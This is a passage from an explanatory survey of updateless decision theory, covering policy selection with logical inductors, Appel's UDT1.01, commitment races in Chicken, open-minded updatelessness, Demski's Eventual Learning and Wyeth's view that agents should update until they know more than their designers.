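One reader of Appel's post thought the difficulty of the calculation didn't matter. He cared about whether the predictor had really not done it beforehand, and whether she would have paid. An agent should ask this, since a predictor who already knew that the digit was even risked nothing by making the offer. But an agent that trusts her completely still has to decide which of its own beliefs to use.

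Appel proposes letting the early self think about each question when it comes up, for a time proportional to the question's length. A trillion has 13 figures and a quadrillion has 16, so the early self gets slightly longer for the quadrillionth digit than for the trillionth, but far too little time to calculate either. The agent therefore pays. If the predictor used a sequence that alternated between even and odd, the early self could answer at once and the agent would keep its money. The agent would also keep its money if the predictor identified the billionth digit of pi by counting aloud to a billion, because it could calculate the digit while she counted.

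### Choosing early how to use later beliefs

An agent that always acts on its latest beliefs has the opposite problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that hasn't yet computed some value, but knows it will take $10 whatever the value is. The agent might want to commit to taking $5 instead. Similarly, people sometimes refuse to answer certain questions even when they have nothing to hide, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have something to hide.

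Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes using both early and late beliefs. The agent runs a logical inductor for *n* steps in total. After a much smaller number of steps, *f*(*n*), it chooses a program that will take the inductor's final beliefs as input and return an act:

$$
\text{program}=\arg\max_{p}\;E_{f(n)}\bigl(U\mid \text{program}=p\bigr),
\qquad
\text{act}=\text{program}(P_n).
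$$

Here *E* with the subscript *f*(*n*) is the agent's expectation at the early stage, and *Pₙ* is its final set of beliefs. One available program picks the act that looks best according to the final beliefs, so the agent can leave a decision entirely to its later self. Another ignores the final beliefs and pays the predictor. The agent also occasionally tries a program at random, which lets it learn what different programs lead to.

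In the pi mugging, the agent pays as long as the digit of pi is too hard to calculate in the first *f*(*n*) steps. Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent could get the same result by committing to ignore the digit. Demski replied that some information should be neither ignored nor updated on, and that a policy can respond to it in other ways.

Policy selection also handles Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can compute for longer than the predictor and so can work out exactly what she predicted. If the agent acts on its final beliefs, it takes both boxes, and a competent predictor learns to leave box B empty. But if the agent chooses its program early enough, the predictor can reproduce that choice, so a program that takes only box B earns $1,000,000. The agent can do slightly better if the predictor fills box B whenever she is at least 95% confident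 that the agent will take only that box. A program that does so just over 95% of the time, and otherwise takes both boxes, earns about $50 more on average.

The same approach works against the researcher who sends a message only if there is a scandal or the agent would pay, but not both. The agent chooses its program before it takes the message into account, and at that point paying has no effect on the chance of a scandal, so it refuses.

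However, the earlier self must not know too much. Suppose a gardener builds an agent to plant flowers but doesn't control what it wants. She examines its code and runs it only if she can predict that it will plant them. The agent dislikes planting but would rather plant than never exist. If it doesn't yet know that it exists when it chooses its program, it chooses to plant. If it starts out with facts about itself that imply it exists, it has no reason to plant, so she never runs it.

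Demski is less sure about the prisoner's dilemma. He thinks it plausible that each player would cooperate slightly more often than it expected the other to, which would push both towards cooperation. But this isn't an equilibrium, since each would do better by cooperating slightly less.

#### A problem that a shorter first stage does not solve

In a problem called Troll Bridge, an agent gets 5 if it stays where it is and 10 if it crosses a bridge. But if it crosses because it is exploring at random, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. It should cross whenever it isn't exploring. Demski sketches an argument that it eventually stops crossing:

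1. Suppose the agent could prove, at its early stage, that crossing yields 0.
2. It would then never choose to cross, so it would cross only when exploring, and the troll would make sure that it got 0.
3. So if there were a proof that crossing yields 0, crossing would yield 0.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can establish step 3 can prove that crossing yields 0. The agent finds this proof and stays where it is.

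A very short first stage would miss the proof. But *f*(*n*) has to keep growing for the early beliefs to improve, so the agent eventually finds the proof. Demski hadn't checked the argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it. Christiano suggested considering a trader who had 90% of the money in the inductor's market and wanted to cross. Demski expected the proof to bankrupt that trader, but he agreed that someone should check.

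#### How long the first stage should run

The length of the first stage decides which muggings the agent pays in. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that calculating the first *k* digits of pi takes *k* steps, and that the agent has a million steps in total. The predictor uses the 150th digit, which is even:

| Length of the first stage | Early steps | Response to the predictor | Total steps needed for 1,000 early steps |
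|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of *n* | 1,000 | Refuses | 1 million |
| Logarithm of *n*, base 10 | 6 | Pays | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |

The agent with the shorter first stage pays in more muggings, but it chooses its program after only six steps of computation. It would need 10¹⁰⁰⁰ steps in total for its early beliefs to get as much computation as the other agent's. Demski offers no principled way to choose *f*. He calls policy selection "just a dirty trick", though one that solves more problems than any other he knows.

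Richard Ngo asked whether a still earlier stage could choose how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that this gives some extra protection but leads the earliest stage to make more silly decisions. He considers the general problem unsolvable, because an agent could know exactly which facts to ignore only if it had already thought about them, and so updated on them, or had been lucky in its prior.

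Demski would prefer to rely on human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore. An agent that ignores too much may give control to beings that nobody believes exist, because its early beliefs took them seriously, while one that ignores too little may miss chances to cooperate.

Choosing from an early stage also helps the agent compare policies. Someone outside a decision problem can swap in different agents and see how each would do. The agent itself can't do this, and theorists disagree about what should change when it imagines acting differently. But at an early stage it doesn't yet know what it will do, so it can estimate the result of each policy by conditioning. Different amounts of early thinking give different estimates, however, and Demski sees nothing that marks one set as correct.

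#### A first stage that keeps learning

An agent can also choose one program for a whole series of decisions. Demski expects that such a program would seldom have reason to replace itself with another of similar speed, since it could consult the inductor's beliefs about what the other program would do and then do that. However, the choice is final, so the agent can't keep thinking about which program to use.

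Soto's variant, slow-learning policy selection, removes this restriction. A small agent recommends policies to a large agent that does most of the thinking. The small agent also learns, but much more slowly. For example, the small agent might work out one digit of pi a day while the large one works out a million. If the predictor asks about the 150th digit on day 100, the small agent doesn't know the digit yet and recommends paying. If she asks on day 200, it knows the digit is even and recommends refusing.

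Judged by its beliefs on day 100, the small agent would have done better to pay on day 200 as well, so an agent of this kind may still want to bind itself. Soto accepts this because he thinks that only a completely updateless agent never wants to bind itself, and that no agent can have all the benefits of both updating and not updating.

### Observations that no policy covers

Appel defines an observation as anything the agent receives that affects what it does. An observation is *plannable* if the agent could decide beforehand how to respond to it, and *unplanned* if the agent couldn't or didn't. In counterfactual mugging, the predictor's announcement that the coin landed heads is plannable. The agent's calculation that paying is worth $45 is also an observation, but it is unplanned because the agent needs the result to write the policy.

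An agent usually doesn't plan for the results of its thinking because there are so many possible results. An agent that will make ten yes-or-no observations has 1,024 possible sequences to plan for. To judge a policy, it may need to know how its response to each sequence affects what happens after each of the others, which takes about a million numbers. If it also planned for every combination of those numbers, recording only whether each was high or low, its policy would need 2 to the power of about a million entries, a number more than 300,000 digits long.

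The argument that an agent that chooses policies can always behave as if it had updated assumes that all policies are functions of the same information. But the information a policy can use depends on how long the agent thinks before choosing it. A policy chosen after two hours can depend on the results of the second hour, while a policy chosen after one hour can't. In the example with the safe and risky options, an agent that decides before calculating the risky option's value can't choose the better policy, because that policy depends on a result the agent never gets.

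An agent's selves may also act against each other if they disagree about how its acts in one situation affect other situations. In simple models, the agent knows these effects from the start, so all its selves agree about them. If it has to work them out as it goes, its selves may reach different conclusions.

Appel's minimum standard is that the way an agent uses its own thinking should never leave it worse off than an act it could have fixed in advance using only plannable observations. Otherwise, the agent would have reason to regret being able to think.

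### Dividing a decision among several selves

Appel's proposed decision rule, UDT1.01, sorts an act's effects by where they occur and uses a different self's beliefs for each kind. The opening post of *UDT1.01* names three kinds. *Causal* effects are the ordinary ones on the future. *Retrocausal* effects are on the agent's past, and arise because something predicted what the agent would do later. *Acausal* effects are on branches that didn't occur, such as the one in which the digit is odd.

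| Effect of the act | Whose beliefs the agent uses |
|---|---|
| On the future | The present self's |
| On the past | Those of the past self who expected to be affected |
| On other branches | Those of the latest self who did not yet know which branch would occur |
| Correction for the later self's predictable errors | Those of the past self who foresaw the errors |

The present self judges effects on the future because it has the most information. It is a poor judge of effects on the past, because it has already seen what happened and would treat it as settled. A past self who had also seen the outcome would have the same problem. A much earlier self would rather leave the commitment to a successor who knew more. So the agent looks for the most recent self who could still have made a useful commitment and had some idea of what it would achieve.

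The agent also can't use the beliefs of a self in another branch. That self can't bind it, and there may be no fact about what the agent would have believed if a digit of pi had been different.

In the pi mugging, the agent uses the beliefs it had just before it learned the digit. If it thought odd and even were equally likely at that point, it pays. Its first guess of 95% doesn't matter, because it had replaced that guess by then.

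#### Keeping a promise

Appel illustrates retrocausal effects with a problem known as Parfit's hitchhiker. In one version, a woman is stranded in the desert, and a driver will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him $10,000 when they arrive. She promises to pay. The following numbers are added to show how the terms combine.

In the desert, she values survival at $1,000,000. She thinks she has a 95% chance of a lift if she is someone who would pay and a 5% chance if she isn't. Being someone who would pay is therefore worth (0.95 − 0.05) × $1,000,000 = $900,000. When she reaches town, she still uses this figure. She compares it with what she now estimates paying would cost her, multiplied by 0.95 because she pays only if she gets the lift.

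Normally the cost is $10,000. But suppose she arrives to find that her daughter needs an operation that she values at $2,000,000, and the $10,000 is all she has to pay for it. Or suppose there is no emergency, but she knew in the desert that she always panics about money in town and would put the cost at $1,000,000:

| | Ordinary day | Real emergency | Foreseen panic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chance of a lift, judged in the desert | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
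| Cost of paying, judged in town | −$9,500 | −$1,900,000 | −$950,000 |
| Correction for foreseen errors | $0 | $0 | $940,500 |
| Total value of paying | $890,500 | −$1,000,000 | $890,500 |

She pays on an ordinary day and breaks her promise in the emergency. The panic would also have made her break it, but the correction replaces the estimate she expected to make in town with the one she made in the desert. The correction does not apply to the emergency because she had no reason to expect it. If emergencies are rare, an exception for them has little effect on the driver's prediction but also rarely benefits her, so their rarity does not change the result of the comparison.

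The promise still gives her some reason to pay the driver in the emergency. If she could borrow enough to pay both him and the surgeon at a total cost of $50,000, paying the driver would be worth $852,500, so she should take the loan and keep her promise.

Panic is only one source of predictable error. Appel's original version of the rule didn't include the fourth term, which appeared unexpectedly in his derivation. He interprets it as a correction for a later self who overlooks the special power of early commitments. For example, a simple buyer may respond to a contract but be unable to predict the seller.

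#### What the proposal guarantees

Appel's result concerns small changes to an agent's existing procedure for turning its calculations into acts after each plannable observation. According to the agent's own beliefs, replacing a little of that procedure with UDT1.01 does at least as well as replacing the same amount with any other procedure. This doesn't make UDT1.01 the best procedure overall. In the red and green button problem, small changes that each look good lead the agent towards the worse of two stable policies.

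Appel also examines how often the agent has to defer to an earlier self. A situation's influence on an earlier event is the amount by which changing the agent's act in that situation changes the event's probability, so a change of 3 percentage points is an influence of 0.03. Roughly, the earlier event dominates the agent's choice when this influence is greater than the situation's own probability.

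If these influences are additive, they can't total more than 1 for any event, because some policy would then give the event a probability above 1 or below 0. The probabilities of the situations in which the event dominates therefore total less than 1, so the agent expects to meet fewer than one of them in its lifetime. In histories that its prior makes very unlikely, the event may still dominate far more often.

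This limit does not hold in some environments. For example, an environment might reward the agent for following a particular policy and punish it severely for any departure. If the agent's prior assigns enough probability to this environment, the agent may follow that policy forever, because nothing it observes while following the policy can show that a departure would be safe.

Appel says the assumptions behind his result are worryingly strong, and he couldn't get the rule to work when a logical inductor supplied the beliefs. The March 2024 index of *UDT1.01* lists five of ten planned posts, and he had intended to give the algorithm in the eighth.

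### Treating a change of belief as an observation

An agent can use an earlier self's beliefs only if that self had an opinion on the question. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences at any time, and later questions may not be among them.

Appel's solution is a market that can calculate an early price when someone asks for it later. In an ordinary logical inductor, traders can base a bet on the price of any other sentence, so the agent may have to calculate all the prices together. Appel puts the sentences on levels, with longer sentences higher up. A bet may depend only on prices from the same level or below, on the same day or earlier, so each price depends on finitely many others. Traders carry their money up from level to level, so they can't spend the same dollar twice.

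Another difficulty is that an updateless agent needs a list of observations to plan for. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* reports that one earlier design was updateless about which logical theory was true, when it needed to be updateless about the results of computations. Being updateless about the theory does not help with a digit of pi, because the digit has the same value under any of the usual axioms.

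Demski and colleagues propose treating the agent's complete set of beliefs as its observation, so that a policy assigns an act to every set of beliefs the agent might come to have. However, a sentence that lists all of tomorrow's prices is much longer than any sentence the inductor has a price for today, so today's beliefs give such lists no sensible probabilities.

Eisenstat's unpublished *Bayesian logical induction*, which Demski and colleagues describe in an appendix, supplies those probabilities. It keeps the inductor's prices for short sentences, apart from some rounding, and sets the prices of long ones by extra rules. If the agent learns that tomorrow's price list will be *Q*, it must adopt the prices in *Q* immediately. If it learns the lists for two different days, it must use the later one. Today's price for a sentence *φ* must also equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices:

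$$
P_{\text{today}}(\varphi)=\sum_{Q}P_{\text{today}}(\text{tomorrow's list is }Q)\;Q[\varphi].
$$

Suppose the agent gives "the digit is even" a probability of 0.6 today, and tomorrow's list will put it at either 0.9 or 0.4. The agent must then give the first list a probability of 0.4 and the second 0.6, because 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. If the probability rises to 0.9 tomorrow, the agent has updated on the observation that the first list is the one that appeared. An updateless agent can plan for that observation as it would for the result of a coin toss.

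These rules make the agent trust its later self. They guarantee that it regards its future changes of belief as learning, in the sense Skyrms requires. But the agent then can't predict how its later beliefs will be wrong, the way Bob can when he plans an evening's drinking, so it doesn't need Appel's fourth term.

Demski and colleagues point out that the rules also allow an unhelpful solution, in which the agent is certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. The average would then be correct, but any change in price would have probability zero, and the agent would have no meaningful plan for it. The inductor's prices for short sentences probably don't support such certainty, so the two sets of beliefs would conflict. The theory needs some way to rule this solution out.

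A second gap concerns acts. To apply UDT 1.0, the agent must estimate its utility given that it would respond to a certain set of beliefs with a certain act. Sentences about such responses are also too long to have prices, so the agent must extrapolate from its beliefs about simpler cases.

Demski and colleagues suggest two further rules that might help. One is that the expected value of a sum must equal the sum of the expected values. The other, proposed by Soto, is that the agent must be at least as confident of each instance of a general claim as of the claim itself, however long the instance takes to write down. For example, if it is 90% confident that predictors always pay what they promise, it must be at least 90% confident that a particular predictor will, even if describing her takes a million words.

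Demski and colleagues also want the agent to act as if it had updated on a calculation whenever its response has no effect in other branches, as it can with demonstration tosses of a biased coin. This would limit the damage from a bad prior, but it isn't yet clear how to do it for calculations. An earlier attempt by Soto and Demski in 2023 produced no tiling theorem, only a version of UDT that Demski and colleagues describe as not very good. They conjecture that some version of the new rules would let UDT 1.0 work for an agent that is still calculating.

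## How much to learn before committing

An agent that learns more before fixing its policy can base that policy on better beliefs. In 2024, Martín Soto argued that committing early has a different advantage, since it lets the agent influence others who can predict it, and that no decision theory fully secures both advantages.

At one extreme, an agent chooses its whole policy from its initial beliefs and never revises it. At the other, an agent using CDT or EDT lets everything it learns affect its choice. In many theories between these extremes, the agent updates on some facts but not others. Soto knows of no objective measure that ranks these theories.

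### A race to commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose these are the payoffs, with A's first:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In a game of Chicken, if driver A is sure that driver B will go straight, A does best to swerve. B can exploit this by making itself unable to swerve and letting A know. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their acts and don't care how their options came about. When two such agents play Chicken, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins. Concern for reputation gives them some protection. For example, a child may refuse to hand over her lunch money because giving in would invite more bullying. But the paper points out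 that this protection can fail if the stakes are high enough or reputation matters little enough.

B can influence A even if A never sees a steering wheel on the road. A may work out, just by thinking about B, that B never swerves. If B foresees that A will work this out and give way, B has a reason to become a driver who never swerves. A may therefore do better to commit before thinking about B at all, and the same is true of B.

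Suppose each agent can either commit immediately to going straight or think about the other first. An agent that thinks first will discover any commitment the other has made and swerve. If both think first, they toss a coin to decide who swerves, and each gets 0 on average.

| | B thinks first | B commits at once |
|---|---|---|
| A thinks first | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A commits at once | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

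This is Chicken again, moved to an earlier time. If A gives a probability *q* to B's committing at once, its options are worth

- Commit at once: (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−10) = 1 − 11*q*
- Think first: (1 − *q*) × 0 + *q* × (−1) = −*q*

Committing is better if *q* is below 10%. Suppose that both agents have barely thought about *q* and guess that it is 5%. Each values committing at 0.45 and thinking at −0.05, so both commit and they crash. Either could have seen that 5% was far too low by considering that the other was in the same position, but each committed to avoid thinking about the other.

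One of Soto's readers doubted that updateless agents could race in this way. The reader argued that neither agent decides first, because an agent that calculates its decision only discovers what its program was always going to do. Soto replied that neither agent knows the result in advance. While an agent is still calculating, it may believe that going straight makes the other more likely to swerve, and may act on this belief without examining it.

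*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* is more optimistic about artificial superintelligences (ASIs). It accepts that committing before reading anyone else's commitments is like playing Chicken, but argues that ASIs have options besides going straight or swerving. It also denies that an agent can gain power by being as immovable as a rock. It argues that such an agent is either stupid or was created by someone more intelligent who had already committed, in which case others will deal with the creator.

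Soto thinks greater intelligence may not be enough. As a Go player improves, it becomes easier for it to beat a human but not a copy of itself. More capable agents can find better ways both to cooperate and to take advantage of each other.

Soto also compares early commitment to a risky bet. Suppose the 5% guess is correct this time, so that committing at once is worth 0.45 per game. A driver who does this in 20 games still has a 64% chance of at least one crash. If a crash ends a driver's career, one who always looks first may last longer, but it may also lose much of what it has to opponents who know it will give way. Soto therefore leaves open which kind of driver would do better in the long run.

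### Learning without giving way

Yudkowsky replied to Soto that an updateless agent can still learn. It responds to news as its earlier self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant to keep to its plans. The only exception he allows is when another agent punishes it specifically for having learned something, and he thinks the punisher would lose by doing so.

Another reader's suggestion shows how this could work in Chicken. The agent first offers the other driver a fair arrangement, such as tossing a coin. If it discovers that the other has committed to going straight, it still goes straight itself with probability *p*. A driver who commits then gets

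(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−10) = 1 − 11*p*,

which is less than the 0 from the coin toss if *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. At *p* = 0.1, committing is worth −0.1. The agent can then find out all it likes about the other driver, because its policy gives that driver no reason to commit. If the driver has committed anyway, the agent loses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 on average, compared with 1 if it always swerved.

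Soto agreed that an updateless agent can plan to use what it learns. But the agent must decide in advance which acts will depend on which information, so it has to rely on the beliefs it has at some early point. It can't avoid this by learning everything first and then choosing what to use, because others could then influence that choice through what it learns.

Agents with different early beliefs may also choose policies that clash. For example, the other driver might consider it fair to go straight 70% of the time and punish anyone who insists on a 50-50 split. Each would see the other as a bully, and they would sometimes crash even though both adopted their policies to discourage bullying. Soto has found no convincing argument that highly intelligent agents would agree on what is fair.

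Yudkowsky's reply therefore answers the claim that an updateless agent must fear information, but it doesn't show that the agent's early beliefs will lead it to a good policy.

One reader suggested instead that an agent be updateless about observations but update on the results of calculations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would lose money in muggings that use a digit of pi, but the reader doubted that such offers would be common. Soto raised two problems. Philosophers since W. V. Quine have questioned whether there is a sharp line between what we learn by reasoning and what we learn from experience. Other agents might also continue to exploit anyone who updates on calculations. In Chicken, the second problem is more serious, because an agent that works out that its opponent never swerves will swerve.

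### Possibilities the agent had not conceived of

An agent's early beliefs may leave out some possibilities altogether. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a post from 2023, asks what an updateless agent should do if it thinks of one after committing to a plan. A *closed-minded* agent keeps to its plan unless it can't, for example because it discovers a rule that forbids the planned act.

An *open-minded* agent works out what its prior should have been, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that is best under this revised prior. It still doesn't update on what it has observed. The post leaves open how to set the revised prior. One natural rule keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same, but critics point out that a new possibility can be a reason to favour one old possibility over another.

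The post illustrates the problem with a version of Chicken in which a perfect predictor moves first and Alice sees the move before she responds. An ordinary predictor swerves if he expects her to go straight whatever he does, and otherwise goes straight. A "crazy" predictor always goes straight. With the payoffs used above, Alice's two policies for responding to a predictor who goes straight have these values:

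| Alice's policy | Ordinary predictor | Crazy predictor | Average if 30% are crazy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 1 | −10 | −2.3 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At first it doesn't occur to Alice that a predictor could be crazy, so she plans to go straight. She then sees the predictor go straight, thinks of crazy predictors, and decides that she should have given them a prior probability of 30%. If she is open-minded, she now swerves. But an ordinary predictor can foresee this, so he goes straight to make her think of crazy predictors, and she gets −1 instead of 1.

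The post considers two properties that Alice might want her policy to have:

- **Optimal in advance:** by her revised prior, no other policy that fits what she has already done has higher expected utility.
- **Unexploitable:** no adversary does best by making her aware of something that leads her to a policy which, by her new beliefs, does worse against him than her old one.

If 30% of predictors are crazy, swerving is optimal in advance but exploitable, and an agent that goes straight to avoid exploitation gives up optimality. If only 10% are crazy, going straight is worth −0.1 and is both optimal in advance and unexploitable. With these payoffs, the two properties conflict only when the share of crazy predictors exceeds 2/11, or about 18%.

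The post defines one form of open-mindedness for each property and favors the form that is optimal in advance. Under Alice's revised beliefs, avoiding exploitation would lower her average payoff from −1 to −2.3.

One reader objected that a commitment is worth less to Alice if she can revoke it. He thought she should account from the start for the possibility that she is wrong about her opponents, and then simply maximise expected utility. The reply was that this could prevent some bad commitments, but Alice would still have to choose which prior to use once a specific possibility occurred to her.

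Kokotajlo objected in a comment on *Open-minded updatelessness* that the race would continue in another form. If people can change Alice's revised prior by doing something she hadn't imagined, they have a reason to commit to strange strategies and let her find out. The response was that this only gives them a reason to teach her things she would have wanted to know at the start, because an Alice who had always known about crazy predictors would also have swerved.

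This response works only if the share of predictors who always go straight doesn't depend on Alice's policy. Suppose the share is 30% only because some ordinary predictors have learned to go straight against open-minded agents, and that it would fall to 10% if Alice were known to go straight. Going straight would then be worth −0.1 and swerving would still be worth −1, so Alice would go straight if her prior took this into account.

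Open-mindedness may therefore not tile. The post gives three reasons why an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded. Keeping to a fixed plan may take less computation. The agent may expect to acquire beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse. Others may also respond differently to a closed-minded agent, perhaps because they can simulate it more easily.

### Letting old uncertainty expire

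Demski's 2024 post *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* argues that an agent may also need to revise a prior that already includes every relevant possibility. Suppose that the predictor in counterfactual mugging tosses her coin once but returns every week for ever. After heads, she asks for $100 each week. After tails, she pays $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid. By the prior, paying is worth

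0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

each week. An updateless agent therefore never stops paying, even though after a hundred weeks it has given up $10,000 for the sake of an outcome that it knows didn't happen.

Several readers were happy to keep paying, and Demski came to think another example was more persuasive. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance that it will live in a world of lizards who reward updating. Like the being who pays people for refusing the predictor, the lizards can make an updateless agent refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth, no matter how long it has lived there, if their reward is large enough. The agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, but a broad prior includes many strange worlds that can affect its choices in this way.

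Demski considers a rule called *Eventual Learning*. At time *t*, the agent applies UDT with the beliefs it had at an earlier time *f*(*t*), where *f*(*t*) grows without limit as *t* does. The agent can therefore take every fact into account eventually, but only after a delay.

For example, suppose the agent in week *t* uses its beliefs from week √*t*, rounded down, and learns in week 10 that the coin landed heads. It pays in weeks 10 to 99 and stops in week 100. By then it has paid $9,000, and the same policy would have earned $900,000 over those weeks if the coin had landed tails. If the predictor tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying, because its old beliefs never include the latest toss.

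Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that UDT can fail to learn what problem it faces. He doesn't insist that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

*In Defense of Open Minded UDT* drew several objections. One reader pointed out that an ordinary Bayesian agent could also have a strange prior, such as a strong belief in a god who rewards people for not eating apples. Demski agreed but thought the problem was harder to solve for updateless agents. Another reader suggested that worlds that reward a behaviour might cancel out worlds that punish it. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel.

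A third reader argued that ordinary UDT already learns what it needs to. Suppose that an AI system doesn't yet know whether rainbows or puppies are valuable, and gives each a probability of one half. If rainbows are valuable, filling the world with them is worth 100. If puppies are, filling it with them is worth 90. The system will see evidence that shows which is true, so the best policy seems to be to make whichever the evidence favours.

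Demski replied that this depends on what the system's hypotheses care about. If rainbows are valuable, they might also be valuable in the alternative world where the evidence favours puppies. He calls hypotheses of this kind *nosy neighbours*. If both hypotheses are nosy, and value what happens in the other world as much as in their own, the ranking of the policies changes:

| Policy | Ordinary hypotheses | Nosy hypotheses |
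|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever the evidence favours | 95 | 95 |

Under the nosy rainbow hypothesis, always making rainbows is worth 100 in each of the two worlds, for a total of 200, half of which is 100. So the system makes rainbows whatever it learns. Nosy hypotheses may make little sense, but Demski argues that a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that is hard to exclude without learning.

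Eventual Learning also gives an agent a reason to change itself. Before the coin lands, paying forever looks better than stopping in week 100, so the agent would want to remove the rule that makes it stop. Demski replied that he knew of no proof that UDT itself avoids such changes, and that an agent with a broad prior would probably modify itself out of ignorance. Demski and colleagues sketched tiling theorems the following year, but these don't settle the question because they assume much of the self-knowledge that such an agent would lack.

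Soto objected that an agent can't both update and not update on the same fact, so paying for a while only divides the gains and losses differently. Demski accepts this. He wants the agent to gain something from being updateless without giving up too much in any one branch. He suggests that the policy might be chosen by bargaining among the agent's hypotheses, which could limit how much the agent gives up in one branch for gains in another, but he hasn't worked out the details.

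### Knowing what the designers know

An agent's designers have to choose its starting beliefs. In 2025 Cole Wyeth, a researcher in algorithmic information theory, argued that agents should keep updating at least until they know more than their designers.

In one of his examples, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On tails, she offers the agent $10. On heads, she gives the agent $1,000, but only if it would have turned down the $10 on tails. Under a prior from before the toss, turning down the $10 has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 = $500, and taking it has an expected value of 0.5 × $10 = $5.

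Now suppose the designers saw the coin land tails before they built the agent. If they give it the prior from before the flip, it turns down the $10 for the sake of $1,000 that they already know it won't receive. Wyeth describes such losses as a tax paid to other universes, and an agent with a very broad prior might accept them for the sake of a great many universes.

Wyeth accepts that a powerful agent would want to become updateless about future decisions. This raises the question of why designers should build an agent that updates if it will want to stop as soon as it can. He answers that such an agent has no strong reason to undo the updates it has already made. It can commit to a policy using everything it knows by then, and designers gain nothing by making it start with less knowledge.

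He suggests two ways to build such an agent:

1. Prevent it from rewriting itself until it is roughly as intelligent as its designers. It may want to change itself during this time, so it may not tile. Wyeth doesn't think this is a terrible problem, because real agents can't fully trust that they control their later selves anyway.
2. Build it so that it doesn't want to rewrite itself at first. The designers could give it a prior that makes it cautious about such changes, or make it trust only them to change its code. He thinks this might be easier in practice than in theory, since useful changes may be hard to find.

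A defender of UDT could reply that the designers should give the agent their own current beliefs as its prior. The agent would then sacrifice nothing for the sake of worlds they had ruled out. Wyeth thinks this would work only if the agent's prior were almost identical to the designers' beliefs.

Demski raises the related difficulty that people don't know exactly what their own prior is. If they had narrowed it to two candidates, and acting on the wrong one could lead to disaster, they would want the agent to find out which was right and update on the answer. Demski and Wyeth therefore both want a newly built agent to do some updating, although Demski also wants to keep some of the benefits of not updating.

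Wyeth's rule can also leave the designers worse off. For example, the gardener who wants her flowers planted would never run an agent that took its own existence into account.

Wyeth and Soto disagree about how often such cases arise. Wyeth thinks the real world contains essentially no problems like Newcomb's, and that people have lost little by not being updateless. Soto thinks situations equivalent to counterfactual mugging are normal when agents bargain strategically. Wyeth's evidence comes from humans, who can't read each other's source code, so it is weaker evidence about programs that can.

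### Whether to think for longer first

Suppose an agent could rewrite itself today to think for another day before fixing its policy. If it trusts its later judgement and nobody reacts to the delay, Good's argument favours the change. The positions differ mainly in how they would have the agent use its results:

| Position | Advice to the agent |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Think for longer, and respond to the results as its present self would want |
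| Soto | Think about subjects that seem safe, and use its present beliefs to decide whether to risk thinking about others |
| Open-minded updatelessness | Think for longer, then follow the policy it should have chosen with its wider awareness |
| Demski | Think for longer, and let old results affect its policy even if recent ones don't yet |
| Wyeth | Keep learning until it knows more than its designers, and only then fix a policy for future decisions |

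In Chicken, the value of waiting depends on how the other driver responds. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the other driver has already committed, and that otherwise it waits to see what the agent does. Committing now is worth 0.45, as before. If the agent looks first and commits only if the other driver hasn't, it can expect

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90.

Now let *s* be the chance that the other driver notices the agent thinking and commits before it has finished. Thinking first is then worth

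(1 − *s*) × 0.90 + *s* × (−1) = 0.90 − 1.9*s*,

which is more than 0.45 as long as *s* is below about 24%.

If Wyeth is right that such problems hardly ever arise, *s* is usually close to zero and the agent should think first. Yudkowsky's reply suggests a way to lower *s*, since a policy of sometimes going straight against a committed driver gives the other driver less reason to commit while the agent is thinking. Soto objects that the agent must estimate *s* before it has thought about the other driver. It will think first if it guesses 10% and commit at once if it guesses 30%, but it can't check either guess without beginning to think about the other driver.
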